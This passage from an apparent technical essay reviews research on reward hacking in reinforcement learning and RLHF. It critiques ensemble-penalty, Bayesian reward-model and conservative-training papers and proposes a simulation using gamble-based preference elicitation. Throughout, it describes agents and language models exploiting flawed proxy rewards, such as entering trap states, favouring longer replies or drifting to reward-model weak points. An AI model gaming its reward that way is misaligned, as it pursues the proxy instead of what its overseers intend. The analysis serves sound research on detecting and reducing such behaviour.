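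Singha's agent uses five separate estimates of the value of each action and three simulated human annotators. With the paper's settings, it scores an action as

average value / (1 + σₘ + σₕ),

where σₘ is the standard deviation of the five estimates and σₕ that of the annotators' rewards. On a 10 × 10 grid with three traps, the agent entered traps 274 times in its last 100 episodes, compared with about 4,290 times for an ordinary agent. This is the reported 93.6% fall in reward hacking. Three other methods, which make learning more conservative without measuring disagreement between annotators, did no better than the ordinary agent.

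Singha also removed parts of the method one at a time, which shows where the improvement came from.

| Version of the agent | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 16.2 |
| Five estimates, no penalty | 14.8 |
| Five estimates and annotators, no penalty | 13.5 |
| Penalty for disagreement between annotators only | 9 |
| Penalty for disagreement between estimates only | 4 |
| Both penalties | 0 |

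Averaging five estimates made little difference, so nearly all of the gain came from the penalty on the spread. But the spread was an unusually good guide to danger in this simulation, because the annotators disagree most at the traps the agent should avoid. According to the paper's appendix, the noise in the third annotator's rewards has a standard deviation of 1.0 at the traps and 0.2 everywhere else. The GSM8K judges weren't built to disagree more about wrong answers, which may explain why the penalty helped so little there. If all three annotators had confidently given the traps high rewards, the penalty on σₕ would not have steered the agent away from them.

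An agent could avoid every trap by standing still, so success also depends on reaching the goal. On the 10 × 10 grid, the average reward fell from 166 to 1.2. An episode lasts at most 80 steps, so an agent that always reached the goal would average at least 10 − 80 × 0.1 = 2 points. This agent must therefore sometimes have failed to reach it, although Singha attributes the low average to its avoidance of the traps.

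The agent's true and observed returns on a smaller grid, with a 40-step limit, are hard to reconcile. Its true return is −4.0, which it would get by wandering for all 40 steps without reaching the goal. Its observed return is 9.1, about what it would get by going straight to the goal. The paper therefore doesn't establish how much the penalty reduced useful behaviour.

The formula also fails when values are negative, because uncertainty then raises an action's score. An action with an average value of −2 and a combined spread of 1 scores −2/(1 + 1) = −1, so the agent prefers it to an action that is certainly worth −1.5. Singha proves that the penalty lowers scores only when values are positive. Subtracting the variance, as in the pessimistic formula we used earlier, avoids this problem.

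The paper's tests with simulated walking robots are less informative. For the Walker2d robot, Singha takes a return of 110 as normal walking and treats much higher returns as signs of exploitation. The new method stayed near 110, while the ordinary methods reached about 350. However, an agent that had only learned more slowly would also look well behaved by this standard.

### A better model can look like better use of uncertainty

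A Bayesian reward model may outperform an ordinary one because it learned better features, even if nobody uses its posterior. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, present a model that illustrates the difficulty. Their network describes each reply by a long list of factors, such as whether it refuses a request or gives step-by-step instructions. The reward is

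r = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + …,

where θₖ is the strength of factor k in that reply and Φₖ is the weight of that factor for all replies. None of these numbers can be negative, and the priors encourage most of them to be close to zero. The model learns a distribution for each strength and each weight, using the Bradley–Terry likelihood. The aim is for a few meaningful factors to determine the reward, while misleading ones, such as length, receive almost no weight.

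The table shows how often several reward models based on Gemma 2B, a small language model, chose the reply that people preferred. All learned from 40,000 comparisons. The first column uses new comparisons from the same collection, and the other two use separate benchmarks.

| Reward model | Same collection | HHH-Alignment | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68.8% | 70.3% | 64.5% |
| Average of three standard models | 69.9% | 72.2% | 65.2% |
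| InfoRM, which tries to filter out irrelevant features | 71.6% | 83.9% | 71.2% |
| Bayesian non-negative model | 74.2% | 83.6% | 72.5% |

Averaging three standard models gained one or two points, while the Bayesian model gained between 5 and 13. The Bayesian model also relied less on length: on difficult pairs in which the worse reply was longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.49 to 0.12. InfoRM achieved much of the same improvement on the two benchmarks, which suggests that discarding misleading features matters more than averaging over a posterior.

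Duan and colleagues also ran a gold-scorer test. For each of 1,000 prompts, they generated up to 405 replies and had each proxy choose one. With proxies based on the newer Gemma 2 model, the standard proxy gave its chosen replies the highest scores, but the gold scorer gave them the lowest. The Bayesian model's choices kept a higher gold score as the number of replies grew. However, the gold scorer was trained on the same collection of comparisons as the proxies, so the test could not reveal biases in that data.

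The Bayesian model chose replies by reward alone, so its advantage can't have come from penalising uncertainty. It could have come from the posterior mean or from the sparse, non-negative structure. To separate these, Duan and colleagues would have needed a version with the same structure but a single value for each strength and weight. They also trained the Bayesian model with five times the standard model's learning rate, which could explain part of the difference. In training, the terms that tie the distributions to their priors had a weight of only 0.00001, chosen for accuracy. In an exact Bayesian calculation, the term for each reply's strengths would have a weight of 1, so the spread of those strengths is not a reliable measure of uncertainty.

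Duan and colleagues used the larger version of their Bayesian reward model to train two language models with reinforcement learning, which raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks by about 7.5 points for one and 0.2 points for the other. They report larger gains, from 62.8% to 75.0% and from 55.7% to 62.3%, but the individual baseline scores in their table average 67.5% and 62.1%. Two benchmarks, on trivia and reading comprehension, account for almost all of the 7.5-point gain. For the second language model, four of the five other reward methods have higher averages than the Bayesian one.

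Two human experts compared 50 pairs of replies from the first language model before and after this training. They preferred the trained model's reply 51% of the time and the original model's 31%. This provides some independent evidence suggesting that the training helped, but a fair test of the Bayesian model would have compared this training with training on a standard reward model.

### Conservative training before optimisation

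Another form of caution is to keep a language model close to a reference version, regardless of where the reward models disagree. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in *Pessimism's Paradox* that too much of this caution can make later reward hacking worse. They trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on comparisons, using direct preference optimisation with three strengths of pull towards the reference. They then optimised each version against the average score of three smaller reward models, and used accuracy on GSM8K as the true reward.

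Their measure of hacking was 31.1 for the least conservative version, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most conservative. To calculate it, they divide the proxy reward and the true reward by their starting values, subtract the true reward from the proxy, and add up the positive differences over the run.

This measure can become unreliable when the starting accuracy is zero, which may have happened in the least conservative run. The formula adds about 0.00000012 to the starting value to avoid dividing by zero. If the first batch contains no correct answers and a later one contains 36%, the second term jumps to about three million. The reported gap in that run did fall to about minus three million. The measure ignores negative gaps, so that run could have received a low hacking score simply because its first batch contained no correct answers. By Sahoo and colleagues' definition, a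 negative gap means that accuracy rose more than the proxy did, relative to where each started, but they interpret the negative gaps as a sign that the proxy overestimates true performance.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The experiment had only one run at each strength, and three unrelated numbers fall in increasing order one time in six. The more conservative versions also had a stronger penalty during the later optimisation, so the experiment changed two things at once. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that conservative training makes a model's replies less varied, which leads the optimiser to the reward models' weak points. But their measure of variety was almost the same for all three versions, at 0.81 to 0.82.

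The idea is still plausible, because a model that starts near its reference can move away from it under later optimisation. But the paper provides little evidence that conservative training makes this worse. The three reward models did disagree slightly more about the most conservative version's replies. However, the optimiser used only their average score, so the paper doesn't test a penalty on the spread of their scores.

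### A direct test of gambles with a posterior

None of these experiments uses choices between gambles, so they cannot show whether a posterior learned from such choices resists over-optimisation better than a standard reward model. A simulation could test this directly, because its designer can give each simulated person a known utility function.

The test could use 1,000 simulated people whose utility for money follows a power curve, with exponents averaging 0.7 (standard deviation 0.2). Using money alone would make the test too easy, because every candidate curve rises with money and an optimiser could not make a large mistake. So the outcomes should have several attributes, such as income, working hours and time with family. Some people's utility should fall sharply when one attribute drops below a minimum, to represent the fragile values in Armstrong's argument.

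**Answers.** Each person would answer with realistic biases. The probability-weighting parameter γ could range from 0.6 to 0.95 and the loss-aversion parameter λ from 1 to 2.25. Choices would follow the logistic response model, with an additional 5% made at random. The designer would run four versions of the test:

- The answers contain no systematic bias.
- The answers are biased, and the assistant's response model allows for the bias.
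- The answers are biased, and the assistant's model leaves the bias out.
- The questions never mention one of the attributes that matter.

Three assistants would learn from gambles and three from plain comparisons. In each group, one would use a single fitted utility function, one would maximise the posterior mean, and one would maximise the posterior mean while penalising the spread. All six should use the same family of utility functions, so that none has the kind of structural advantage that Duan and colleagues' model had.

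Each assistant would receive the same number of answers, perhaps 10, 30, 100 or 300 per person. Gambles take more effort than plain comparisons, so the designer should repeat the test with half as many gambles as comparisons.

A penalty might also help because it changes which options the assistant picks, even if the spread contains no useful information. To check this, the designer could add an assistant that penalises each option using the spread of another option chosen at random. If this assistant does equally well, the posterior's estimates of uncertainty did not cause the gain.

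The assistants would choose from the same pool of lotteries over outcomes, starting with one lottery and quadrupling the number up to 65,536. By the formula for best-of-N sampling, choosing from 65,536 lotteries corresponds to a KL divergence of about 10. A separate search could then construct new lotteries to maximise each assistant's score, since an optimiser may find options unlike any in the pool.

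The main result would be each person's true expected utility from the chosen lottery, plotted against the amount of optimisation. If the difference between two methods varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.1, 1,000 people are enough to detect an average difference of 0.01. The designer should also record how often the true utility of the chosen lottery falls inside the assistant's 90% interval, because the optimiser's curse applies to the lottery that is chosen. People may endorse their own probability weighting, so the designer should score the results both with and without it.

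We can estimate what will happen in the third version from our earlier example. The person's true exponent was 0.62, but an assistant that ignored her probability weighting estimated it at 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.02. It would estimate her utility for $30,000 at 0.55, when it is 0.47. The posterior standard deviation of that utility is about 0.013, so the pessimistic formula with β = 0.5 would subtract only 0.0002, about 1/400 of the error. Penalising the spread should therefore make almost no difference in this version, and more questions of the same kind would make the penalty even smaller. In the second version, gambles should have a clear advantage over plain comparisons whenever the options differ in risk.

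The same test could work for text with one change to the usual gold-scorer design. The gold scorer's scores, rescaled to between 0 and 1, would serve as a simulated annotator's utilities. The annotator would compare pairs of replies as usual, but would also sometimes choose between getting one reply for certain and a gamble on the best and worst replies. Researchers could then train one copy of a network on gambles and another on the same number of plain comparisons, and optimise against each. This would show whether gambles recover a known utility function more accurately. It would not show that the function matches any real person's utilities, because the gold scorer's scores would still come from plain comparisons.

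Researchers would need real people for that. They could interview each participant twice, once with gambles and once with plain comparisons, and train a separate assistant on each interview. Each assistant would then choose a lottery from the same large set. The participant would pick one of the two lotteries, without knowing which assistant chose it, and play it for real money.
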